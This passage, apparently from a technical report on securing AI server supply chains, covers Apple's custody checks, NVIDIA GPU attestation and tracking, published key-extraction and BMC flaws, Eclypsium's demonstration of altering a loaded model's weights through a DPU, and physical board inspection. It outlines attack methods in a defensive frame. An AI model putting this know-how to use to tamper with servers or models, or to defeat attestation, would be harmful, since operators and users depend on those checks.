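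Apple calls the next check, at the data centre, "extensive revalidation". Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple does not mention taking a second set of images. If it relies on the first set, the images would help an investigator later, but detecting tampering in transit would depend on the seal and the tamper switch.

A server that passes the custody check gets a certificate for keys held in its security hardware. A user's device won't send data to any server whose certificate it can't validate, so a server that fails the check is automatically prevented from receiving user data. In many companies, a failed check would presumably only be reported to staff by email.

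Apple extended the system to Google Cloud in 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the new servers use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models. Apple maintains an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, so no one can change or delete old entries without detection. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires evidence from two independent roots of trust.

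A ledger like this makes it difficult to add an unlisted server to the fleet unnoticed or to rewrite a server's history after an incident. It cannot correct an entry that was wrong from the start, so a card that already contained a hidden function when someone registered it will remain listed in good standing. Apple is also in a weaker position here than with its own servers, because other companies designed the GPUs and processors. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview period, with more technical detail to follow.

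Other cloud companies have the same problem. Microsoft, which has promoted its own confidential ledger for Azure's hardware supply chain, warns that the people who handle a server have many chances to tamper with its hardware or firmware.

### What Apple's auditor tested

The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) has twice audited how Apple prepares its own servers for Private Cloud Compute. The first report covers the year to 31 July 2025, and the second covers May 2025 to April 2026, so there is no gap between them. Both are SOC 3 reports, which are short audit reports on a company's internal controls.

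According to Apple's description in the EY report of June 2026, a server gets its certificate through a signing ceremony, which may cover thousands of servers and requires members of three separate Apple teams to take part. Each server has to pass five checks run by software. The software also looks for certificates that the offline signing hardware issued outside a ceremony, which a dishonest employee might use to approve a bad server. Apple's stated requirements include a chain of custody over the hardware's whole life and proof that the chip is authentic and has not been tampered with.

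EY tested Apple's controls and concluded with "reasonable assurance" that they worked throughout the period. It did not test the physical security that three outside companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, provide at data centres Apple uses. Apple reviews those companies' audit reports once a year. EY also gave no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity programme or the integrity of its AI services. The report describes only servers with Apple's chips, so it does not cover the Google Cloud extension.

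The audit is decent evidence that Apple followed its procedure, but not evidence about the circuits inside the chips, and EY does not present it as such. EY says that controls may miss, among other things, weaknesses that manufacturers design into components, failures at vendors, and persistent, well-equipped attackers. A SOC 3 report leaves out the individual tests and their results, so readers cannot tell how many servers EY examined. EY's terms also forbid most outside readers from relying on the report.

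### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Apple's process ends with servers that Apple controls, whereas NVIDIA wants to find out where its GPUs are after it has sold them. In its Fleet Intelligence service, a small open-source program on each server sends data about the hardware to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA first described the service in December 2025 as an optional tool for tracking power use, errors and overheating, and announced its general release in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026).

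The service also reports each GPU's identity. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it can cryptographically confirm that components in Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems are authentic. The older Hopper GPUs can send data, but the service does not run this check on them.

NVIDIA's software has used data from the GPU together with network delay to estimate the GPU's location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the server can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts it within about 500 km. Someone can add delay to make a server look farther away, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Measurements from several places narrow the area.

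In practice, cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so the area can be much larger than an investigator would like. The method also requires proof that the GPU itself sent the reply, because otherwise a computer in Singapore could answer for a GPU in Shenzhen.

NVIDIA is requiring more companies to use Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that computing providers in Southeast Asia now have to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections after delivery, but it has not disclosed penalties, a timetable or how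 it will verify locations during audits.

All this serves US export control, where the operator is the possible suspect. It is less useful to an operator who wants to check the hardware. The main benefit for them is a continuous inventory, which could reveal that a GPU has disappeared or that a repair technician has installed a different one. The location estimate is of little use to an operator who can check in person where the GPUs are.

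NVIDIA says the service also monitors only NVIDIA GPUs and CPUs, so it doesn't cover drives, power supplies or added boards. An operator worried about NVIDIA itself learns almost nothing, since NVIDIA supplies the chip, the reference values and the service that compares them. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that the software cannot disable GPUs or change how they behave. Customers can check this for the open-source program, but not for the firmware in the GPU. They also have to let the program send data out of the building, which a cautious operator might reasonably refuse.

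### How records fail

Physical inspections can fail too. In 2026 smuggling cases, US prosecutors alleged that people diverting AI servers to China used dummy servers to deceive inspectors and moved labels from real machines onto the dummies. If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted the machines and read their serial numbers could have found nothing wrong. A better inspection would involve switching on the servers and having each GPU sign a challenge with its own key, which a relabeled dummy could not do.

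Accurate papers can also omit where a part has been. The nonprofit C4ADS investigated GPU sales between 2022 and 2025 and found restricted chips reaching China through research projects, shell companies and shipments via other countries, according to Tom's Hardware. It identified GPUs worth $13.4 million moving along regional trade routes. Each sale along the way can have a proper invoice. An operator who buys used GPUs faces the same problem, because accurate papers from the last seller reveal little about earlier owners.

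Some sellers will label a part however the buyer wants. In an investigation published in 2012, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a fictitious company and bought 16 military-grade electronic parts through online trading platforms. None was legitimate. Twelve were suspected counterfeits, with markings that imitated authentic parts. GAO had ordered the other four using part numbers it had invented, and sellers supplied parts anyway.

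GAO's result shows that a matching part number is poor evidence when the seller knows which number the buyer wants. It does not show how common fakes are among new servers, because GAO chose a risky market and asked mainly for rare or out-of-production parts. The usual remedy is to buy only through authorised channels, although some of the tampered Ledger wallets in the October 2026 thefts came from an authorised reseller.

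A record that was correct on arrival can also become wrong later. In a shared data centre, building staff, contractors and other companies' technicians may work near the operator's racks. Someone left alone there for a few minutes could replace a memory module or network card with a similar one. If the replacement has a different serial number, the operator will find it by repeating the arrival inventory.

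The delay matters because other evidence disappears. Apple, for example, expects the companies that host its servers to keep camera footage for 90 days. If an operator with the same retention period checked its inventory twice a year, it could discover a swap months after the footage was gone.

### What happened before the record began

Suppose an infected computer on a network card maker's production line adds a hidden function to the cards' firmware. The cards go to a server factory, where software reads the correct model and serial numbers and the manufacturer signs the list of parts. The server arrives with its seals intact, and the buyer's tool finds that every part matches the list. The operator now has a complete and accurate record of where the card has been, but nothing in it reveals that the card is compromised.

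A platform certificate records a server's condition only from the point when the server maker scans the assembled machine. Apple's images start a little earlier, with the components. By either point, a foundry has already made the dies and another company may have packaged them, months earlier and perhaps on another continent. Any alteration during those stages becomes part of the "original" condition that the later checks protect.

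The operator can ask for earlier records, such as signed statements from component makers and the foundry's production lot numbers. These help guard against theft and substitution between factories. But the first record always relies on a manufacturer's own statement about what it made.

Custody records are still worth keeping in case someone finds a bad part. Intel's data files, for instance, include batch and lot numbers. If a laboratory found altered firmware in one network card, an operator with similar records for its cards could look up which other servers had cards from the same batch and disconnect those first.

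## Checking identity and firmware with cryptographic attestation

In attestation, a part must prove that it holds a secret key from its manufacturer and sign a list of the firmware it has loaded. This is harder to fool than an inventory check, which a part with a copied serial number can pass. An operator can run attestation on thousands of servers over a network without opening them.

Passing attestation is good evidence that a chip is genuine and loaded firmware its vendor published, but much weaker evidence that the chip does only what its documentation describes.

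### One GPU, step by step

Attestation uses digital signatures, as platform certificates do. It also uses hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint.

On NVIDIA's GPUs, attestation supports confidential computing, a feature that encrypts a customer's work so that whoever runs the server cannot read it. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper generation and left much of it undocumented. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works on the H100 from patents, intercepted messages and the parts of the driver with public source code. For one GPU, the steps are:

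1. During manufacture, the factory burns a unique identity key into tiny fuses in the silicon. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. NVIDIA issues certificates that tie this key to the company. The H100 has a chain of five, which leads back to NVIDIA's own root certificate.
3. When the GPU starts, it hashes its firmware. Engineers call the hashes measurements and the process measured boot.
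4. The operator's verification program sends the GPU a fresh random number, or nonce.
5. The GPU puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with an attestation key, which also has a certificate in the chain.
6. The program checks the signature and the certificates, asks NVIDIA's online service whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

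The GPU returns a report R = (N, m₁, …, mₖ) and a signature on R, where N is the nonce and each mᵢ is the hash of one piece of firmware. The program accepts the report if the signature is valid, N is the number it just sent, and every mᵢ equals its reference value rᵢ.

The nonce prevents an attacker from recording a good report and replaying it after changing the firmware. NVIDIA uses 32-byte nonces for its DPUs, which gives 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so a collection of old reports almost certainly won't include one with the right nonce.

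If everything matches, the GPU is only "assumed to be in an expected state" (*EnclaveX*, 2026). On a Blackwell server, the CPU also supplies a signed report, and the GPU releases the keys that protect its traffic only after the certificate chain validates, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A customer who has set this up properly can keep a model's weights off a machine that fails the checks.

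### SPDM, DICE and Caliptra

Attestation relies mainly on three standards. One is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry group DMTF, which defines the messages. It has separate commands for requesting certificates, sending a challenge and collecting measurements. NVIDIA (2025) lists all three commands as supported by its network devices, along with a 384-bit hash and a 384-bit signature scheme. The shared format lets an operator query a network card and a GPU in much the same way.

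The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from the Trusted Computing Group, covers where the keys come from. The chip combines its fixed secret with the hash of the first firmware it loads:

derived secret = F(fixed secret, H(firmware))

The chip then generates its working keys from the derived secret, so altered firmware gets different keys and cannot sign as the original. Only the chip's earliest code handles the fixed secret, so a bug in later firmware should not expose it.

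Caliptra is a design for the circuit block that does all this. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project (OCP), a group that shares data-centre hardware designs. It gives chipmakers a common root of trust, the component whose keys and first code the other checks rely on without verifying. Its circuit description and firmware are open source, so outsiders can look for mistakes in them. They still can't tell whether a particular GPU contains the unaltered design, or what the surrounding circuits do.

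### BMCs, DPUs and network cards

Other parts besides the GPU are also worth checking. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes SPDM attestation for ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards, the BlueField-3 DPU and the sixth-generation NVLink switch. These include the ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 cards in a DGX B300.

A BlueField-3 needs two reports because it is a computer with a second, smaller computer, the BMC, attached. According to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, a security controller inside the DPU holds the measurements for its processor cores and network functions, and a separate root of trust holds those for the BMC. The operator requests both reports through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers.

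The request therefore passes through a BMC, which the operator may also distrust. A compromised BMC cannot forge a DPU's signature, but it could block the request or send it to a different, clean card. The operator should check that the identity in the certificate matches the one on record for that slot, and should treat a missing report as a failure.

| Part | Can it attest? | What the report covers |
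|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU, Hopper or later | Yes | Startup firmware, plus firmware that the driver loads into the GPU |
| Recent Intel or AMD server CPU | Yes, for confidential virtual machines | The machine's initial contents and the CPU's security firmware |
| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 | Yes | The card's firmware |
| BlueField-3 | Yes | Processor cores and network functions, with a second report for its BMC |
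| NVLink switch | Yes for the sixth generation; earlier ones vary | Switch firmware |
| The server's main BMC | Only if the board has a root of trust for it | BMC firmware |
| Solid-state drives and PCIe switches | Depends on the model | Device firmware |
| Memory modules, power supplies and power-up logic | Normally not | Nothing |
| Boards and cables | No | Nothing |

The parts in the last two rows generally have no protected key for signing. An operator can read the version numbers that a power supply reports, for example, but modified firmware could report the same numbers.

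The reference values usually come from the company that made the part. NVIDIA certifies its network devices and supplies the hashes they should match. Anyone can download the values for its GPUs, network cards and switches, as IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* explains. But NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else for the separate roots of trust on its boards (NVIDIA, 2026).

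Customers who use a second company's service may still depend on NVIDIA. When a customer verifies an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU together through Intel, NVIDIA's service still checks the GPU against NVIDIA's values. An operator can avoid trusting an online verdict by running the comparison on its own machines with NVIDIA's open-source tools. The expected hashes still come from NVIDIA, however, so as with Fleet Intelligence, the check offers little protection against NVIDIA itself.

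### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that someone with a secret key certified by the manufacturer signed these measurements after receiving this random number. NVIDIA goes a good deal further, describing attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". To get from the signature to a chip that behaves as documented, an operator has to accept several other premises:

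- Nobody has copied the key.
- The code that took the measurements is honest, and measured everything that matters.
- The firmware behind the reference values is benign.
- Nothing has changed since the measurement.
- The circuit matches its design, and the design has no hidden function.

Researchers have found exceptions to the first four in real server equipment. They don't make attestation useless, but some are serious.

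### When the key gets out

AMD's server processors contain a small secure processor that signs attestation reports. Its keys depend on the firmware version, so that someone who breaks into an old version cannot sign as a newer one. The scheme starts from a root secret s₂₅₅ in the chip and hashes it repeatedly:

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

Firmware with security version v gets a key derived from a secret, sᵥ, which is produced by repeatedly hashing a root secret. Version 10's secret is the root hashed 245 times, and version 9's is the root hashed 246 times. A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so version 10 can compute version 9's secret, but version 9 can't compute version 10's. This protection works only if nobody obtains the root.

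Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the root secret on EPYC Milan, the first generation with this scheme. They ran their own code on the secure processor by exploiting a firmware-loading flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details. AMD had blocked reading of the sensitive fuses but had not properly restricted writing to them, which let Shen and Qin work out the secret. An attacker who has it can sign a report for any firmware version, including a fully patched one that the machine isn't running.

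The attack doesn't require physical access, but it does require full control of the host's software and a way to rewrite the board's firmware chip, which Shen and Qin did through the BMC. They demonstrated it on one processor model, and AMD's later generations may be safe from it. Still, the result is a bad sign for attestation generally, because AMD had designed the scheme specifically to remain secure even if old firmware was compromised.

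An attacker with physical access can also steal attestation keys. In TEE.fail, published in October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to place a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the encryption leaked enough for them to recover attestation keys from Intel machines with current firmware. They extracted secrets from AMD's system too.

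With a forged CPU report, the TEE.fail team could make unprotected GPU work look protected, though they did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU. Two other 2025 projects, WireTap and Battering RAM, attacked servers that use the older DDR4 memory, and the Battering RAM device cost about $50. The references in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) list TEE.fail and Battering RAM in the proceedings of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference.

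Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind lie outside their threat models, the lists of attacks they promise to resist. AMD had already stated this exclusion in a white paper cited by Shen and Qin. NVIDIA's threat model is slightly broader. It includes attackers who can remove GPUs or tamper with the connection to the CPU but, as Gu and colleagues note, excludes those who open the chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside.

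The reply is reasonable for an operator that keeps its servers in a locked hall, because a stranger with tools and free access to a server is already a serious security failure. It is less reassuring for a customer that rents a machine and relies on attestation because it doesn't trust the owner. It also leaves a gap in the supply chain, because a server spends days or weeks with shippers and installers, and someone who extracted a key then could presumably keep using it after delivery.

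A stolen key is most useful when the verifier accepts any genuine chip. An attacker could then run a customer's work on an unprotected machine and sign the reports with a key taken from a server in a basement. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a further proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation whose premises make physical attacks infeasible. More simply, an operator checking its own fleet can accept reports only from chips on its inventory. Neither measure helps if the thief copied the key of a chip on the inventory, and both depend on physical security.

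### What the measuring code leaves out

In attestation, the GPU's own firmware collects the evidence about the GPU. If that firmware had a hidden function, it could put the expected hashes in the report no matter what else was running, and the signature would still be valid.

Outsiders can't easily rule this out. Gu and colleagues could not settle which of two processors inside the H100 produces the report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They point out that the answer doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But a research team that can't determine which processor produces the report can't vouch for the code that produces it either.

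Accurate measurements can also cover less than their names suggest. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes altering the NVIDIA driver and loading it into the operating system's kernel. Attestation still passed, even though the report included "driver" measurements. A reply explained that these measurements cover firmware the driver loads into the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

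The operator therefore has to check the driver another way, normally by measuring the operating system as part of the CPU's attestation. Someone who sees a match beside the word "driver" could easily assume that the driver has already been checked.

BMCs have had a more basic problem with how they check firmware. Many validate new firmware before installing it, but *Signed and Dangerous* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) presented two new flaws in how Supermicro's BMCs did this. The flaws stemmed from an earlier bug that Supermicro had already fixed. An attacker with administrator access could use them to install altered firmware that the BMC accepted as genuine. After that, the BMC's own reports about its firmware can't be trusted. A separate chip that measures the firmware from outside, like the one on the BlueField-3, gives much better evidence, although its code also has to be correct.

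### Matching firmware with serious flaws

A reference value identifies a file but does not show whether the file is safe. In *Broken Trust*, Matrosov and Pagani (2026) counted about 8.9 million lines of C code in one BMC's startup code, kernel and libraries, compared with 6.5 million in a default build of the Linux kernel. A matching hash confirms that all of this code is what the vendor released, but does not rule out mistakes in it.

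NVIDIA's offensive security team analysed a BMC firmware package that is common in modern data centres, working from a device image without the source code. NVIDIA reports that the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

In August 2026 the security researcher HD Moore, a co-founder of runZero, disclosed far more vulnerabilities. Kerner, in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports a total of 123 confirmed ones across eight vendors, most of them unpatched. Some let an attacker without a password take over the BMC and then run code on the server itself. Moore described these controllers as "effectively a sanctioned backdoor to whatever your real hardware is".

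One flaw was in OpenBMC, open-source firmware that NVIDIA's BlueField cards, Supermicro's newest servers and several large cloud companies use. An attacker could log in as any user by sending an invalid privilege level, which made the BMC fall back on a default key in OpenBMC's public code. In another case, Supermicro had added a fixed password to stop its BMCs from leaking password hashes, but attackers could use that password to gain access. The password counts as a hidden function even though Supermicro meant it as a repair. A BMC with either flaw could pass attestation because it would be running the firmware its vendor released.

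Before this work, roughly 12 percent of the BMCs on runZero customers' internal networks were open to anyone who could reach them, without cracking a password. With the new flaws, that share rose to about a third. The share of exposed BMCs on the public internet rose from about 8 percent to 21 percent. runZero's customers are not a random sample of companies, so the figures for internal networks could be too high or too low.

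Weak passwords are another problem, because attestation checks for changed firmware and an intruder who logs in with the right password doesn't have to change any. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet. Two-thirds of them gave out password hashes, which can be used to guess the password, before anyone had logged in. This weakness dates from 2013. Supermicro ships each server with a unique password of ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour.

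Old firmware with a known flaw can still match its reference values, because in the procedure that *EnclaveX* describes, the verifier reads the version numbers in the GPU's report and downloads the reference values for those versions. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind a set of values, and the claims listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the revocation status. An operator should also keep its own list of acceptable versions, because NVIDIA could take a while to revoke the certificate for a flawed one.

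### Eclypsium's attack on a running model

Measured boot records what a machine loaded during startup, but much of what matters in an AI server happens later. On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration in which it changed an AI model's answers by altering the model in memory after it had loaded.

The researchers tampered with the models' weights, the numbers they use to process information. One model then gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home rather than go to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News.

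Eclypsium used an NVIDIA platform for its attack and said the same approach could work on other companies' hardware. The attacker generally had to have network access to the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings had to be off. From the DPU, the attacker could read and change the machine's memory directly.

Other work makes the DPU route plausible. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Stas Lyakhov and Jesse Michael report that they bypassed a check on startup software in the BlueField-3, installed malicious code that runs when the card starts, and attacked the host's memory from there. NVIDIA's Argus service uses the same kind of access for defense, inspecting parts of a server's memory from the BlueField to look for intruders, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions*.

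Eclypsium's report describes the problem as an "integrity gap" between the files that passed verification and the model producing answers, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). An operator could hash the weights on disk and verify every GPU, get valid results from both checks, and still serve an altered model a minute later. The DPU's own report would expose the intruder only if the attack changed something the DPU measures.

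The altered answers can be subtler than the chest-pain example. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes a scenario in which a small change leads a coding model to write software with a particular security weakness. That would be much harder to notice and could spread into whatever the customer builds. This is only a scenario, though. Geller also reports Eclypsium's view that the host machine is the easiest target, and an attacker who controls the host already has simpler ways to change a model.

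NVIDIA took part in the work, which *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents as a partnership. But an NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and had not found "anything the industry wasn't previously aware of". The spokesperson added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that defences exist, but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them.

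Both companies have a commercial interest here, since NVIDIA sells the platform and Eclypsium sells firmware security. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure* advertises a service that compares AI servers' firmware with a database of over 30 million known files. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN called them credible. One was Joe FitzPatrick, the trainer quoted in the Supermicro story, who considered the attacks basically the same as other direct memory access attacks.

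NVIDIA is probably right that specialists knew this could happen, but the demonstration is still useful to operators because many real servers run with protective settings off. It is not evidence that anyone has done this to a working AI service. The main lesson is to verify memory protections as well as firmware, and to treat control of a DPU or BMC as potential control of the model.

### Independent firmware review

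Attestation can confirm that a card runs version 28 of its firmware, but not what that version does. An operator usually can't find that out without the source code. The OCP's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (SAFE), which started in 2023, assigns this work to an outside security company.

The vendor hires a reviewer from an OCP-approved list to examine the source code. The vendor and the reviewer keep the detailed findings private, but the reviewer also writes a short signed report for publication, which identifies the exact firmware by its hash and lists any serious problems that remain. An operator can then compare the hash in the published report with the hash in the device's attestation report and the vendor's reference value. If all three match, someone other than the vendor has examined the code that the device loaded.

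This is the best available way to test whether reference firmware is benign, and large buyers could reasonably demand it in their contracts. It also means that customers don't each have to negotiate for source code. The vendor still pays the reviewer, which gives the reviewer a reason to stay on good terms with the vendor, but publishing the report under the reviewer's name provides some protection against careless work.

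Time is a bigger limit. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 8,900 hours, or more than four working years, to read as much BMC code as Matrosov and Pagani counted. Much of that code is Linux and other public software that many people have already examined, so a sensible reviewer would concentrate on the vendor's additions, the login system and the update process. That is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, but it could well miss a backdoor disguised as one in an obscure part of the code.

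The reviewer also has to confirm that the source code produces the firmware file with the published hash, ideally by compiling it independently. Otherwise a vendor could show the reviewer clean code and ship different firmware. A review goes out of date with the next firmware update, so operators may have to choose between a reviewed version with a known flaw and a patched version that nobody outside the vendor has read. If the flaw is serious, they should usually install the patch.

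Even excellent firmware review doesn't examine the circuit. If someone changes the circuit but leaves the firmware intact, the GPU still hashes the right files, signs with its genuine key and passes attestation. A GPU with a hidden function in its original circuit design would pass in the same way. Attestation also doesn't challenge implants on the board, like the ones in the Ledger wallets that passed their authenticity check, so an operator has to open the server to look for them.

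## Opening the server and inspecting its boards

An operator can find an added part by opening the server and looking, but there are many parts to check. In Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*, Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware trainer whom Bloomberg quoted in its Supermicro story, counts at least ten components with firmware on a server motherboard, a hundred active logic components and a thousand passive ones, such as resistors. Inspecting them all thoroughly costs six or even seven figures. FitzPatrick tells most people who ask for such an inspection that they don't need it, because attackers have easier ways in through firmware.

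A less thorough inspection can still find the cruder kinds of tampering. River Loop Security (2018), a hardware security company, inspected Supermicro motherboards in this way to test Bloomberg's claims and found no suspicious chips. It had no schematic, the drawing that shows how a board's parts connect, so it was in much the same position as an ordinary buyer.

### Photographs, weight and the parts list

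Inspectors should photograph the machine before taking it apart, then both sides of each board. An ordinary camera is enough for most of this. Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Big Hack Explained*, put the price at $100 to $5,000 and the time at seconds per image. (They retell Bloomberg's disputed story as fact, but their comparison of inspection methods doesn't depend on it.) Inspectors need an optical microscope for anything smaller than the printing on the board.

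Weighing is a quick but weak check. River Loop repeats an online story about a credit card company that weighed every device it received and found that this wasn't enough. An extra gram adds only about 0.0006 percent to the weight of a 168 kg DGX B300, so weighing the individual cards makes more sense.

Inspectors next identify every part and compare the results with the bill of materials, the list of parts that belong on the board. FitzPatrick suggests asking the vendor for the most detailed documentation it will provide, which a large customer can get more easily. Inspectors should start with unexpected modules and repair wires, and ask the vendor whether they belong there. If a part is still unexplained, they read its markings and measure its inputs and outputs while the system runs. Then they remove it, copy any firmware, open the package, which destroys the part, and compare the chip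 with a known good one.

Specialists routinely identify the parts on a board. River Loop Security does so in almost every assessment, often to find out whether customers got what they thought they had bought. *Framework for Automatic PCB Marking Detection and Recognition for Hardware Assurance* (Dizon-Paradis, Capecci and colleagues, 2023) proposes software that would build the parts list from the text and logos on a board. Such software must be trained on many labelled photographs, and *FPIC* (2022) describes the shortage of them as a serious obstacle.

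A parts list doesn't show what the parts connect to, so River Loop removed the cases and internal shields, collected the chips' documentation, and followed the copper traces with high-resolution scans and electrical probes. It looked for parts that linked seemingly unrelated systems, such as an external serial connection wired to the storage controller. It examined remote management and circuits with direct memory access most closely, since an implant there could do the most damage.

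An in-circuit tester can automate some of the probing by touching many points on the board and checking their electrical values, at a cost of about $20,000 or more, according to Mehta and colleagues. It is good at finding missing parts and bad solder joints, but it misses an implant that doesn't affect the points it tests.

### Reading the memory chips

Inspectors should copy the data from the memory chips before they X-ray the board, because X-rays can change it. Frontgrade's *UT8QNF8M8 64Mb QCOTS Nor Flash X-ray Inspection Considerations* (2025) recommends reprogramming flash memory after X-ray inspection.

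River Loop extracted the contents of the Supermicro boards' memory and compared them with firmware from its archives. This avoids relying on a possibly compromised component to identify its own firmware. The two often differed for harmless reasons, because the memory also held configuration data and its empty areas read as long runs of ones. River Loop wrote software that compared the files byte by byte and measured how random each region looked, so that its staff could concentrate on differences that might be code.

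Trammell Hudson's demonstration implant, which altered the BMC's firmware on its way from the flash chip, would pass this check. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2025) explains that the implant worked by changing ones to zeros, so it could write a program into the runs of ones that River Loop's software had to treat as empty space. Anyone who read the flash chip directly would get the genuine firmware. A BMC that checks a signature on the data it receives would detect the change, wherever on the board the implant was.

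Hudson also described an easier attack that doesn't change the firmware. On some boards, an implant can connect to the pins of the BMC's serial console, wait for it to start, and send a single Enter keystroke to get administrator access without a password. Reading the memory wouldn't reveal this implant either, but an inspector might see it attached to the pins.

### X-raying hidden joints and inner layers

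A camera can't see the solder joints beneath many chips or the layers of wiring inside a server board, but X-rays show both. River Loop X-rayed some areas to trace wiring and to check for components buried between the layers, as Bloomberg had alleged. FitzPatrick recommends X-raying the whole board and comparing it with the layout.

A flat X-ray image shows all the layers on top of each other. Computed tomography (CT) combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional model, but it is slower. One commercial machine takes about an hour for an average scan. A cheaper setup in *Absorption and Phase-Contrast Microtomography Using Direct X-Ray Detection* (2026) took about 4.2 hours to image a single chip 3 mm across. Imaging a whole motherboard in fine detail would presumably take many such scans.

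CT images aren't always clear. *PSF-Informed Reconstruction* (2026) found that two established ways of building the model left overlapping artefacts on a circuit board and did not fully resolve some faulty solder joints and air bubbles. The paper's own method gave sharper images. X-rays alone also can't identify most components, so inspectors still need the photographs and the parts list.

Whether the server can go back into service depends on the X-ray dose. *Effects of x-ray exposure on NOR and NAND flash memories* (Sharma, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2016) reports no changed data after normal flat imaging or a CT scan lasting up to an hour. In one type of flash chip, errors began at 250 to 450 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. Half an hour of flat imaging usually delivers about 15 gray. A copper filter 0.3 mm thick prevented errors for up to nine hours at the highest power setting used.

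Other parts have much lower dose limits. Microchip's *PCB Inspection Guidelines* sets a limit of 0.15 gray for two families of programmable logic chips, which is a hundredth of the dose that Sharma and colleagues' half-hour inspection would deliver. Servers use programmable logic chips to control power-up and reset, though not necessarily chips from these two families.

X-rays may also damage the memory inside GPU packages. In a study published in SMT007 Magazine, Intel exposed memory in a chip package to 3.5 gray, about three times its maker's limit, and found no errors, but warned that the memory might become less reliable over time. According to CircuitNet, the limits for such memory are not readily available. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025) left CT until last and classed it as destructive because of the radiation. An operator should probably also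 leave CT until last when inspecting an expensive GPU, or keep the X-rayed unit as a reference sample.

### Watching the running machine

Some implants are easier to notice when they are working. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) describes measuring a trusted board's power use, both idle and busy, and checking other boards for significant deviations. A thermal camera can also show unexpected heat from a part or from rerouted wiring.

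The method is much less sensitive on a whole AI server. An implant using 0.1 W would add about 0.0007 percent to the 14.5 kW that a DGX B300 draws, and normal changes in workload would hide it. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting it if they measured one board at a time, or the server on standby with only the BMC running.

Radio monitoring could find an implant like the one in the Ledger wallets, which had its own mobile connection. But that implant sent its data only after capturing the recovery phrase, so inspectors would have had to set up a wallet while monitoring for transmissions. Similarly, they would need to monitor a server while it starts up, loads a model and handles requests.

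Inspectors should record network traffic on every port, including the BMC's, from outside the server, because a compromised server could leave traffic out of its own logs. River Loop lists detailed network analysis and low-level radio analysis among its usual techniques. These tests don't damage the server, but they find only implants that are active during the test, so they could miss one like the NSA's beacon, which stayed silent for months.

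The steps in the table are in a sensible order, except that inspectors should finish watching the running machine before they unsolder anything. The equipment prices come from a 2020 survey by Mehta and colleagues.

| Step | What it can reveal | Does the unit survive? | Equipment | Time or price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and weigh | Added parts and wires, changed labels | Yes | Camera, optical microscope, scale | Seconds to minutes per image; $100 to $10,000 |
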